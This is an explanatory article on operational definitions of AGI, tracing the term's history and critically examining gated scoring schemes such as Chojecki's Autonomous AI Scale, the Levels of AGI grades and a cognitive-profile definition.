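# Defining full AGI by a set of gates: parity across task families, planning, orchestration, self-improvement and competitive cost

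## What AGI has meant, and what an operational definition must do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad competence, usually judged against that of humans. People disagree about its exact meaning. Several AI companies say they intend to build AGI, some government strategies refer to it, and forecasters publish dates for its arrival, but they often mean different things by it. Some researchers want to replace the loose term with a checklist of measurable conditions, all of which a system would have to meet. The most explicit checklist is the "Full AGI" level of the Autonomous AI (AAI) Scale, which Przemyslaw Chojecki published in November 2025. Its conditions cover professional-level work in every family of tasks, long-range planning, running teams of agents, sustained self-improvement, and cost.

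### History of the term

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper that the Maryland researcher Mark Gubrud wrote for a nanotechnology conference. It warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could each destabilise relations between military powers. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples ranged from organising a mine to planning a battle. The systems did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as a factory or an army could use them in place of people.

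The phrase spread separately from Gubrud's paper, through a book that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002. The book was about machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and its working title was "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but "strong AI", the term then in use, implied that a chess champion like Deep Blue was weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The finished book, *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), presented the term as a name for research explicitly aimed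 at engineering general intelligence in the short term.

The term AGI was partly a protest against the direction of AI research. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that its early users thought the field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone else's research.

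In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, and according to Mitchell, the common definitions of AGI gradually dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which measures AGI against the labour market. The definition does not exclude physical work, and "most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages, which would give quite different thresholds. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity but did not define AGI.

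Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that many people now use AGI to mean something superhuman, although generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could respond to questions about nearly anything. Musser concludes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues call the result an illusion of consensus, in which people who share a word assume that they share a goal.

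### What makes a definition operational

An operational definition of AGI specifies how competent evaluators should test a system and which results qualify it as AGI. Two teams that apply the definition to the same system should reach the same conclusion.

The idea of an operational definition comes from physics. Percy Bridgman, at Harvard, worked at pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he had to think about what "pressure" meant where no instrument could measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that in 1927 he wrote that a concept is nothing more than the corresponding set of operations. Philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard that doctrine as extreme. A workable definition of AGI doesn't need it, since evaluators can use a test to decide whether a system counts as AGI and still think there is more to intelligence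 than the test.

People measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the moon with a timed beam of light. Bridgman thought these were, strictly, two concepts of length that deserve two names. He would let them share one name only if both methods gave the same number, to within experimental error, wherever both work. Rival definitions of AGI must meet the same condition to share the name, because they all apply to the same machines.

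Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, gave AI its first example of an operational substitute, before the field had its name. He wanted to know whether machines can think, but he argued that starting from the ordinary meaning of "think" would turn the matter into an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Human players therefore set the pass mark, and typing prevents tone of voice from influencing the interrogator. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of move explication, the deliberate replacement of a defective everyday concept with a more precise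 one that suits some purpose.

Interpretations of Turing's game differ on what follows when a machine loses. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* describes the orthodox reading, on which a machine thinks if and only if its behaviour in the game matches a human being's. Proudfoot (2024) argues instead, in *The Turing Test*, that Turing considered success sufficient for thinking but not necessary, because he recognised that an intelligent machine might play badly, and that the game was therefore not a definition. The distinction matters for AGI because anyone who writes the term into a contract or a law needs a rule for deciding when a system does not qualify as well as when it does.

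Such a rule also has to settle details that a one-line definition leaves open. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds at least three open choices in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. More careful work has similar gaps. Scientific American noted that *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper that grades systems from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", doesn't specify which tasks evaluators should use, how many tasks separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to establish the human benchmark. Meredith Ringel Morris, the paper's lead author, called the choice of tasks an active area of research.

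A precise definition can still be a poor definition of AGI. Leaked documents reportedly showed that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI by a sum of money, $100 billion. An accountant could check whether a company had earned that sum, but the company could earn it from a fairly narrow product, or build a very general system and fail to earn it. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the figure as profits, while other accounts give it as revenue. The difference matters because a fast-growing company might reach those two totals years apart.

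### What different definitions count as the achievement

Aguilera Briones sorts definitions by asking what each one counts as the unit of achievement. Apart from the sceptics who decline to name a unit, the answers fall into five kinds:

- Task performance: Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.
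- Economic substitution: under OpenAI's Charter, the achievement is to do paid work better than people do it.
- Breadth and depth levels: *Levels of AGI* grades a system by how well it performs and also by how wide a range of tasks it covers.
- A cognitive profile: a proposal by thirty-three authors compares a system with a well-educated adult on separate mental abilities, which the authors took from a psychological theory of human intelligence.
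- Efficiency in learning new skills: François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, measures how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it.

Suppose a company builds a system that writes and codes as well as professional writers and programmers. It can also hold a sensible conversation on most other subjects and do simple work in them, but it remembers nothing it did the week before.

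On Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view, this system is AGI because the range of things one can ask of it is open-ended, and its memory hardly matters. Under the Charter it very probably is not, because writing and coding make up a minority of paid work and the system only matches professionals rather than outperforming them. *Levels of AGI* gives a grade instead of a yes or no. The likely grade is "Emerging", for systems about as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, since excelling at two things does not make a system better at the others. Under the cognitive-profile definition the system is not AGI, because long-term memory storage is one of the required abilities. For Chollet, the description omits the one fact that matters, which is how much experience the system needs to get good at unfamiliar problems. Someone would have to test that, and the system might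 do well, since solving a puzzle in an afternoon does not require remembering the previous week.

The forgetting itself is hard to define. Suppose the company lets the system keep a diary and read it every Monday morning. Whether the system then counts as remembering depends on whether the evaluators allow notes, a condition that a one-line definition omits. METR uses AGI to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including complex projects that last months. This system's skills are too narrow to meet that definition, with or without the diary. But if they widened to cover most office work, whether it qualified could depend on how good the diary is.

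Aguilera Briones applied a similar test to a real dispute, the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the performance-based family of definitions. It did not hold under the levels, cognitive-profile and skill-learning families, and the economic family could not settle it without evidence that machines were actually replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration alone, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the particular verdicts deserve little weight today. The split among them is harder to dismiss, because the families measure different things. These definitions fail Bridgman's condition for sharing a name, since they give different results for the same machine.

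Better evidence about what machines can do would settle some of this disagreement, but probably not all of it. Someone who thinks general intelligence is the ability to learn will not be persuaded by a long list of jobs that a machine does well, and someone who cares about wages has little reason to look at how well it solves puzzles.

### Rival uses of "full AGI"

Adding "full" has not removed the ambiguity. In the chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre makes "full" AGI synonymous with superhuman general-purpose AI, meaning a system that can perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and can also acquire new skills and apply its abilities in new domains. He concedes that this is a very high threshold, which no individual human meets. The nearest human equivalent would be a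 large group of top experts. He places superintelligence above full AGI and two categories below it. "Expert-competitive" systems do most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy, and "human-competitive" systems work at roughly the average human level.

From here on, "full AGI" means AAI-4, the second-highest level of Chojecki's scale, unless the text names another author's use. Aguirre's definition requires performance at the level of the best experts, while Chojecki's requires only parity with people who do the work for a living. Chojecki also requires sustained self-improvement and a competitive cost. Aguirre expects full AGI to be cheap and thinks it could improve itself, but his definition requires neither. A system could therefore, in principle, be full AGI by one definition and not the other.

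### Why some authors use gates

Aguirre also gives two reasons why "human level" is a bad threshold. First, people differ enormously in how well they do any given kind of mental work, so there is no single human level. Second, ability has many dimensions, which may be correlated differently in machines than in people, so an AI system will be far ahead of us in some respects while still behind in others.

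The second reason is the main argument for gates. A gate is a condition with a stated threshold that a system must pass, and strength elsewhere cannot make up for failing it. If evaluators reduce an uneven system to one average score, excellent coding can hide a lack of memory. If they use a one-sentence definition containing the word "most", whoever applies it decides which weaknesses to overlook. With gates, the forgetful system above would fail any gate that required it to carry a project across months, however well it wrote, and evaluators could identify the gate it failed.

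Gates also make disagreement easier to locate. A critic who thinks that cost has nothing to do with intelligence can object to the cost gate and keep the others, which is hard to do when a definition combines all its criteria into one. But a list of gates takes more work to write, because each gate needs a test, a threshold and an argument for why a system that fails only that gate should not count as AGI.

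## The proposed gates for full AGI and how a system would be scored

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to define terms like "AGI" and "superintelligence" by numerical conditions that a system must meet. The paper is a single-author theoretical preprint, not an established standard, but it is a clear example of a gated definition. The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much energy they can extract, and Chojecki wanted an equally memorable scale for machines, with a measurement at each level.

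He thinks the existing ladders, including OpenAI's five levels and Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, have three gaps. They have no score across many dimensions that penalizes uneven abilities. They don't measure how fast a system improves itself. They also have no auditable test of whether a system keeps working when its surroundings change and can extend its own abilities.

Chojecki's scale starts at AAI-0, scripted office automation that breaks when a web page changes slightly. AAI-1 is a language model with a few tools. A system reaches AAI-2 when it improves itself in at least one domain for a week. At AAI-3, which he calls "baby AGI", it improves in several domains, keeps projects going for a month and learns to use a new tool on its own. AAI-4 is full AGI and AAI-5 is superintelligence.

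### From a task to an axis score

A measurement starts with a battery, which is a fixed collection of tasks together with everything evaluators need to score them. The evaluators sort the tasks into families of at least five tasks each. For each task, they write a rule that turns a record of the system's work into a quality score between 0 and 1, and they set a passing score. They decide how to count the resources used, such as computing time and human operators' minutes. They also prepare a stock of interface changes, which Chojecki calls drifts, such as renaming the fields of a web form, adding a screen to a booking process or updating a software library.

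For each run, the evaluators draw a task, a drift and a seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random elements so that others can repeat the run. The system then works within its budget while logs record what it does. The evaluators use the logs to measure the quality of the result, the number of actions the system took without interruption, the longest chain of dependent steps it completed, and the cost. They include drifts because a system that has memorised where the buttons are will do well on a frozen copy of a website but badly on the live one.

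Each axis, meaning each measured dimension such as planning or memory, has its own formula for turning these observations into a raw result. The raw results are in different units, so the evaluators convert them to a common scale with two anchors. The lower anchor L is what a strong but feasible baseline achieves, for example a well-tuned single agent. The upper anchor U is a reference target, for example the performance of an expert team. If r is the raw result, the axis score x is

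x = clip((r − L) / (U − L), 0, 1)

where "clip" means that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.

The raw result for memory, for example, is the average of two numbers, one for how slowly the system forgets over days and one for the share of logged facts it can retrieve. If a system's memory half-life is twice the minimum its evaluators will accept, Chojecki's formula gives it 0.61 for the first number. If it also retrieves 85% of the facts, its raw result is 0.73. If the baseline agent gets 0.25 and the expert team gets 0.85, the system's axis score is (0.73 − 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.25), or 0.80. That meets the memory threshold for AAI-3 (0.70) but not for AAI-4 (0.85).

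If the evaluators had recruited a slightly more forgetful team of experts, whose raw result was 0.80, the system would score 0.87 and pass, even though its raw result had not changed.

Chojecki asks evaluators to publish the anchors and keep them fixed while a leaderboard runs. This stops anyone from moving them after seeing the results, but it doesn't settle where they should be, and he places the upper anchor inconsistently. In the main definition, it is an expert team or the ceiling of a hard set of problems. Later, when he lines his scale up with tests of human cognition, it is the level of a typical well-educated adult. So a score of 0.90 could mean "nearly as good as the experts" or "nearly as good as an educated person with no training in the job". This is a large ambiguity for a level whose first condition is professional parity.

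### The ten axes and their thresholds

The ten axes measure the following:

- **Autonomy:** how many actions the system takes without interruption, up to a cap.
- **Generality:** the share of task families in which its average quality reaches that family's threshold.
- **Planning:** the length of the chains of dependent steps it completes, relative to a target length.
- **Memory:** how slowly it forgets and how much it can retrieve.
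- **Tool economy:** how many of the required kinds of tool it can use, and how well it copes when they change.
- **Self-revision:** the gains from changes it makes to itself, compared with a frozen copy and weighted by how little people helped.
- **Sociality:** how much better it does with several agents than with one on the same total budget, minus a penalty for deadlock and chatter.
- **Embodiment:** for robots, reliability, safety, and agreement between simulated and real performance.
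- **World-model fidelity:** the accuracy of the probabilities it gives to checkable statements, compared with a reference predictor.
- **Economic throughput:** the number of tasks it completes at the target quality per dollar.

Chojecki gives default thresholds for each level and allows particular domains to tighten them over time.

| Axis | AAI-3 ("baby AGI") | AAI-4 (full AGI) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.75 | 0.90 |
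| Generality | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Planning | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Tool economy | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Self-revision | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Sociality | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Embodiment | optional | optional |
| World-model fidelity | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Economic throughput | 0.60 | 0.80 |

He also describes AAI-4 in words. A full AGI reaches parity with human professionals in every family of tasks. It scores at least 0.9 on planning and at least 0.7 on sociality, which he explains as orchestrating teams of agents or people. It keeps improving itself across domains, with a self-improvement coefficient κ (kappa) at or above a minimum κ*. κ measures how much the composite index, a single score made from all the axes, rises per unit of resources used. A full AGI also delivers finished work at a cost competitive with that of expert teams, and it keeps passing two closure tests, one for maintaining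 its performance and one for expanding it.

The description requires parity in all task families, but the table sets the threshold for the generality score at 0.90. The table also has thresholds for autonomy, memory, tools and world-model fidelity, which the description leaves out. The safest reading is that a system must satisfy both the description and the table. Chojecki gives no value for κ*. Evaluators have to choose a positive number and publish it before an audit begins.

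Embodiment is optional so that the scale can cover software that has no body. For such systems the embodiment axis has no weight in the composite score, so software could qualify as full AGI without doing any of the physical work that Gubrud had in mind in 1997. Robots face stricter conditions. A robot at AAI-4 must score 0.90 on embodiment, recover on its own from 90% of common faults, go at least 500 hours without a major or critical safety incident, and complete projects in unfamiliar workspaces for what an expert team would cost.

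### The two closure tests

Maintenance closure tests whether a system keeps working without human maintenance. The evaluators record its composite index, then change interfaces and update libraries for a set number of days, during which no human may repair anything. The system passes if it holds a set fraction of its original index. For AAI-2 the defaults are 80% and seven days, so a system that starts at 0.60 must stay at 0.48 or above for a week. At AAI-4 a system must sustain this, but Chojecki specifies neither a longer period nor a higher fraction. Under the defaults, a full AGI could apparently lose a fifth of its measured ability in a week and still pass, which seems lenient for a system meant to match professionals.

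Expansion closure tests whether a system can add to its own abilities. The system must find, install and integrate at least one new family of tools, then do significantly better on tasks that need them. It is hard to show that the new tool caused the improvement, because a score can also rise if the second round of tasks is easier or an outside service becomes more reliable. Chojecki proposes running a frozen copy of the old system for comparison and then switching the new tool off, which is called ablation.

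Suppose a system scores 0.60 on a set of delivery-planning tasks, discovers a mapping service, and then scores 0.70. The frozen copy goes from 0.60 to 0.61 over the same period, so the gain due to the system's own change is 0.10 minus 0.01, or 0.09. The evaluators then disable only the mapping service. If the score falls back to about 0.60, the service produced the gain and the system passes. If it falls only to 0.68, most of the gain came from something else, perhaps rewritten instructions, and the system fails this test even though it improved.

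This is a sound causal test as long as the frozen copy's score stays roughly level. Chojecki wants the score after ablation to match both the old score and the frozen copy's trend, which is impossible if the frozen copy's score has moved a lot. The tool requirement is modest, though. One new tool family is enough for AAI-3, however easy the tool was to find or learn, so an agent could pass by finding a well-documented weather service and reading the manual.

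### How evaluators assign a level

The evaluators first compute the composite index. They then check the gates for AAI-4 and, if the system misses any of them, move down to AAI-3 and repeat. They review the logs of both closure tests and check that the measured κ is statistically distinguishable from noise and lasted long enough. The system gets the highest level at which it passes everything. The evaluators then sign a report that includes the axis scores, logs and seeds, so that others can recompute the result.

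In the default version, the composite index has no threshold of its own, so the gates alone determine the level. Consider a system that scores 0.95 on every axis except memory, where it scores 0.65. It fails AAI-4, which requires 0.85 on memory, and AAI-3, which requires 0.70. It is therefore rated AAI-2, the same level as a system that scores half as high on most axes. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether memory is essential to general intelligence or a good filing system can replace it.

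An operational definition requires that two competent teams reach the same verdict. Under Chojecki's proposal, they probably would if they shared a battery, anchors and a value of κ*, but probably not if each team chose its own. The proposal is closer to a template for operational definitions than to a finished one, because it leaves evaluators to choose the tasks, the anchors, κ* and a number of smaller constants, and its checklist for future users consists largely of blanks to fill in.

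### Results or cognition

Chojecki calls his definition results-driven. He says his tests cover what a system can reliably do, whereas those in the thirty-three authors' cognitive-profile definition cover what it can think.

He has two reasons for preferring results. First, people usually define AGI by results anyway, so models of human cognition can guide a definition but can't supply it. This is not very persuasive, because two of the better-known definitions, Chollet's and the thirty-three authors', rest on something else. Second, he expects AGI to come from many agents working together more than from any single model, and he suggests that researchers look to societies and civilisations for guidance. This argument is better. People don't judge a company by its average employee's memory, and if fifty agents together deliver good software, a memory test on one of them is mostly irrelevant.

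But he partly departs from this argument in the same paper by adding cognitive minimums for promotion to AAI-2 and AAI-3. A system must match the median human on working memory and delayed recall, at least 85% of the items it retrieves must be verified, and no more than 5% may be hallucinations. He defines the hallucination rate as the share of items that fail verification, so the 5% limit already requires 95% to be verified and makes the 85% minimum redundant. The redundancy looks like a slip. For AAI-3, he also requires an overall score on a core set of mental abilities about equal to that of a typical educated adult.

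So the scale is a hybrid, and it shares the cognitive side's problem of how to treat a forgetful system that keeps a diary. Chojecki lets each test suite specify whether its recall tests allow tools, which would presumably include a diary.

### The planned tests and what exists of them

The tasks would come from OWA-Bench, short for Open-World Agency Benchmark, which Chojecki describes as six suites.

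The longest is ProjForge. An agent receives a product brief, a list of desirable features and an empty code repository, and has thirty days to build and maintain small but realistic software, such as a minor online service. During that time, the evaluators introduce new library versions, changes to a provider's usage limits, bugs and outages on a schedule the agent cannot see. The agent must provide the full repository history and weekly release notes that explain what went wrong. It may not switch off the tests or submit a mock-up.

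MultiCrew is the suite for testing teams. A group of agents, which evaluators can choose to supplement with human collaborators, splits one brief into roles such as design, implementation and review. They can send only a limited number of messages and must record every hand-off. Some of their instructions conflict from the start, new constraints are added late, and members may become unavailable. Where the rules require separate roles, one unrestricted agent may not take over all of them.

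The other suites are narrower. In ToolQuest, an agent finds and combines online services whose access keys and data formats change. In ChangeSurf, it completes a task on a website, such as making a reservation, while the layout shifts between attempts. In SelfRev, it proposes changes to itself and keeps only those that pass a significance test and an ablation. The optional RoboSim2Real trains a robot in simulation and then tests it in the real world. Apart from the robot, this is all work at a computer, and much of it is the work of a software company. None of the suites covers medicine, law or teaching, so evaluators would have to write their own tasks to test parity in those professions.

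Anyone who wants to score a system would also have to write the tasks, code and scoring software, because Chojecki released none of these with the paper and left them to future work. He scored no real system. His only results are synthetic numbers for four imaginary types of system, to show what a report could look like.

The numbers in his example are a little careless even as an illustration, and readers shouldn't take them as estimates of where current AI stands. The strongest of the four, an "orchestrator" that plans and directs other agents, is supposed to be approaching AAI-3. It clears the AAI-3 threshold on only one of the nine axes, tool economy, though it misses several others by a few hundredths. An ordinary language-model agent gets a zero for self-revision and a composite index of 0.40, although under his formula a zero on any axis makes the whole index zero.

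As of October 2026, a few web and preprint searches had found no release of OWA-Bench and no use of the scale by anyone else. These searches were limited and could easily have missed a release on a personal website. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) is a separate proposal with a confusingly similar name.

### How the levels changed in December 2025

Chojecki returned to the subject three times within about two weeks and changed the definition as he did so. In *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025), he made self-improvement the central problem of AGI, ahead of any particular benchmark score. A day later, again as sole author, he restated the whole scale with different levels in *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025). He cites the November paper as the source of the scale but doesn't mention the considerable differences between the two versions.

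AAI-0 used to mean automation that runs a script almost entirely unattended, but it now means narrow systems that need human oversight at every step. Self-improvement used to begin at AAI-2, which now describes a broadly capable assistant with a short memory. AAI-4, which he labels "AGI", now requires sustained, autonomous self-improvement across diverse batteries. He compares this to superintelligent performance, which previously had its own level.

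The description of AAI-4 no longer includes professional parity or the orchestration of teams, and cost appears only as a budget within which the system must work. κ now only has to be above zero, rather than above a published minimum, and he measures it per unit of time. In November he measured it per unit of resources, because a rate over time mixes up how efficiently a system improves with how fast its owner spends money. Under the December definition, a company could raise its system's κ by doubling the budget.

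Suppose a system does office work at the level of a mediocre trainee but improves slightly every week, on every battery, without human help. It would fall far short of full AGI under the November gates, but it fits the December description of AAI-4 fairly well. Chojecki says each level has a minimum score for every family, which might exclude this system, but he gives no numbers. A system that matched professionals in every family at low cost but had stopped improving would fail under both versions.

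The December version is stricter in one respect. A system's score for each family is now its worst result on any battery in that family. A system that gets 0.95, 0.93 and 0.60 on three planning batteries scores 0.60 for planning, whereas an average would give it 0.83. This extends the idea behind gates to the tests within a single family.

It also creates a practical problem, because the number of possible batteries is unlimited and evaluators can't run them all to find the worst. *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space* (Chojecki, 2025) had already offered a solution. It treats all possible batteries as points in a space, with similar ones close together, and assumes that a system's score changes with distance at a rate of at most L (a different L from the lower anchor). If every possible battery lies within a distance δ of one that the evaluators have run, and the system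 reaches the threshold on every battery they ran, then its score on any battery is at least the threshold minus 2Lδ. With a threshold of 0.90, L equal to 1 and δ equal to 0.05, the guaranteed score is 0.80.

The mathematics is fine, but the whole argument depends on the assumption about neighbours. Chojecki himself opens the December paper by observing that a system can excel on one dataset and fail catastrophically on nearby tasks. He could reply that two such tasks are not close in his space, even if they look close to us. The guarantee would then hold, but evaluators couldn't tell from looking at the tests whether they had run enough of them.

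## Parity with professionals across all task families

Chojecki measures parity with professionals on the generality axis. A system "covers" a family of tasks if its average quality there reaches the family's threshold. With N families, the raw result is

G = (number of families whose average quality is at least τ) / N

where τ (tau) is the family's threshold.

This formula compares a system with professionals only if evaluators base τ on professionals' performance. They can set τ either as a percentile relative to baselines they have checked or as a fixed performance target. To test for parity with accountants, they need to give accountants the same tasks and set τ at the level the accountants reach. If they pick 0.6 because it seems reasonable, the resulting generality score won't show whether the system matches professionals.

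### "All" families or nine in ten

Suppose a battery has 20 families and a system covers 18 of them. If the anchors are 0 and 1, its score is 0.90, which meets the threshold in Chojecki's table. But his description of AAI-4 requires parity across all families, and this system falls short in two, say law and bookkeeping. He repeats the "all" requirement in two later passages, so he probably means it. If he does, the 0.90 threshold is redundant, because a system that covers every family has a raw result of 1.

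Changing the anchors can make the table's rule stricter or looser. Few teams are good at everything, so suppose the expert team covers 18 of the 20 families and the baseline agent covers 5. The anchors are then 0.25 and 0.90. A system that covers 17 families scores (0.85 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25), or 0.92, and passes. If the expert team covers all 20, a system that covers 18 scores 0.87 and fails.

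There is a decent argument for allowing some failures. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) leave open what share of tasks a general system must pass. They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, because people are also uneven and still count as generally intelligent. But under the 0.90 rule, a full AGI could be hopeless at law, the kind of weakness gates are meant to expose. Evaluators could compromise by requiring professional parity in 90% of families and a lower minimum in the rest.

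### What the averages hide

A legal family might have five tasks and a threshold of 0.75. A system that scores 0.95 on four of them and always gets zero on the fifth, checking whether a filing deadline has passed, would average 0.76 and so cover the family. But a law firm would not consider a lawyer who always got that check wrong to be as good as its other lawyers.

Comparing each result with the task's own passing score would catch this, but the generality formula doesn't use those scores. Evaluators could instead require the system to pass every task, though that rule would also fail good systems by chance. A system with a 99% chance of passing each of 100 tasks would pass all of them only 37% of the time, so evaluators would have to repeat the runs and judge each task by its pass rate.

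The score also depends on how evaluators group the tasks. Take the system that covers 18 of 20 families and keep all its results the same:

- If the evaluators split one of the failed families into three, and the system fails all three, it covers 18 of 22 and scores 0.82.
- If they instead split four of its strong families in half, and it covers all the halves, it covers 22 of 24 and scores 0.92.
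- If they merge each failed family with a strong one of the same size, averages of 0.60 and 0.95 become 0.78. The system now covers 18 of 18 and scores 1.00.

Requiring parity in every family stops evaluators from diluting a failure by adding families where the system is strong. The minimum of five tasks per family also limits how finely they can split families, but they can still hide a failure by merging a weak family into a stronger one. They should therefore fix the families before they see any results. An official classification of occupations might be a good starting point, because nobody designed it to favor a particular AI system.

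### Which people, which tasks and which conditions

"Professional parity" is more specific than "human level", but it still leaves much undefined. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) note in *Pathways to AGI* that companies' definitions of AGI could refer to the best human at each task, a randomly chosen human, an average human, or many people together.

These standards can be very different. If asked to prepare a small company's tax return, a random adult would probably get it wrong, while a well-educated adult with a free weekend might produce something acceptable. The median accountant would get it right and find the usual deductions, and the best team at a large firm might find savings that the accountant missed. A system could easily do better than the educated adult and still do worse than the accountant.

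Parity seems most naturally to mean matching the median professional, though Chojecki doesn't specify this. Even that standard is demanding when it applies to every family, since no accountant is also a median architect and a median translator. Morris and colleagues use a similar standard. Above their lowest level, they compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English writing against people who are literate and fluent in English. But it isn't always clear who has a skill. For example, the median person who knows the rules of chess would lose almost every game to the median tournament player.

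Choosing the tasks is harder. Morris and colleagues think it is impossible to list everything a general system could do, so they want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks that people value in real life. They would include learning new skills, understanding other people's states of mind, and knowing when to ask for help. Testing for knowing when to ask for help fits badly with Chojecki's autonomy axis, on which a system scores higher the longer it acts without interruption. A system that stops to ask the client about an ambiguous brief, as a good architect would, could score lower for doing so.

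Fletcher and Vu Khan doubt that well-specified tasks can establish parity with professionals. They argue that human intelligence shows most clearly when goals conflict and information is incomplete, while benchmarks mostly reward success on coding problems and exam-style questions. This seems right for much professional work, where a large part of the job is figuring out what the client needs. Chojecki's planned suites do include conflicting instructions and late changes, but somebody still has to write a rule for scoring the results.

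Evaluators also have to decide what tools and how much time each side gets. Morris and colleagues leave the question of tools open, but they give the example of testing whether a self-driving car is safe enough. Comparing the car with a person driving without any modern safety technology would not be very informative, because that isn't the realistic alternative.

The same reasoning complicates professional parity. If evaluators compare a system with professionals who use no AI, the standard stays fixed, but fewer people may work that way over time. If the professionals can use the system being tested, the system can match them only if they add nothing to what it does alone. It could fail this much stricter test even if it easily beat every unaided professional. The time allowed also matters, because a system that beats an expert given an hour may lose to the same expert given a week.

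Help from the people using a system can also distort the result. Morris and colleagues estimated that the image generator DALL-E 2 was at their Expert level in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write prompts that produced its best results. A company's engineers might bring a system to parity when ordinary customers could not.

### Percentiles and cognitive domains

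*Levels of AGI* expresses performance in percentiles. An Emerging system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A Competent system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th, and an Exceptional system the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. A general system must reach a given level on most cognitive tasks to earn that grade.

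Professional parity is closest to the "Competent AGI" level, which no public system had reached when Morris and colleagues assigned their grades in September 2023. They rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging" because they judged these systems competent at short essays and simple coding but not at mathematics or factual accuracy. Those grades are now three years old and are weak evidence about current systems.

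*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires a system to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing a century of ability tests to see which scores tend to rise and fall together.

The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI score", and 100% means AGI. Each domain is divided into smaller parts. General knowledge, for example, covers common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth 2% each. One common-sense question is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread.

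Hendrycks and colleagues specify the kinds of tasks a system must solve and have people score the results manually, rather than supplying an automatic test. Anyone can try the tasks on a system, and testers can add the best evaluations available at the time. This makes the definition less vulnerable to companies that train for a fixed test, but it also leaves more to the testers' judgement, so two teams are more likely to disagree.

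The current version of the paper gives these scores:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
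| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total more than doubled, but the gains were uneven. A third of the 30-point gain came from seeing and hearing, and three domains did not improve. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

The total can hide this kind of weakness because it is a sum. A system with no long-term memory storage and full marks elsewhere would score 90%, the same as a system that scored 90% in every domain. Only the 100% mark works like a set of gates, because it requires full marks in every domain. The equal weights are also debatable, since they count quick reactions and fast reading as much as reasoning. This choice favours breadth, and the psychological theory doesn't require it.

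In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Others may have scored newer models, since anyone can run the tests. The 57% is best read as a record of what GPT-5 could do in 2025.

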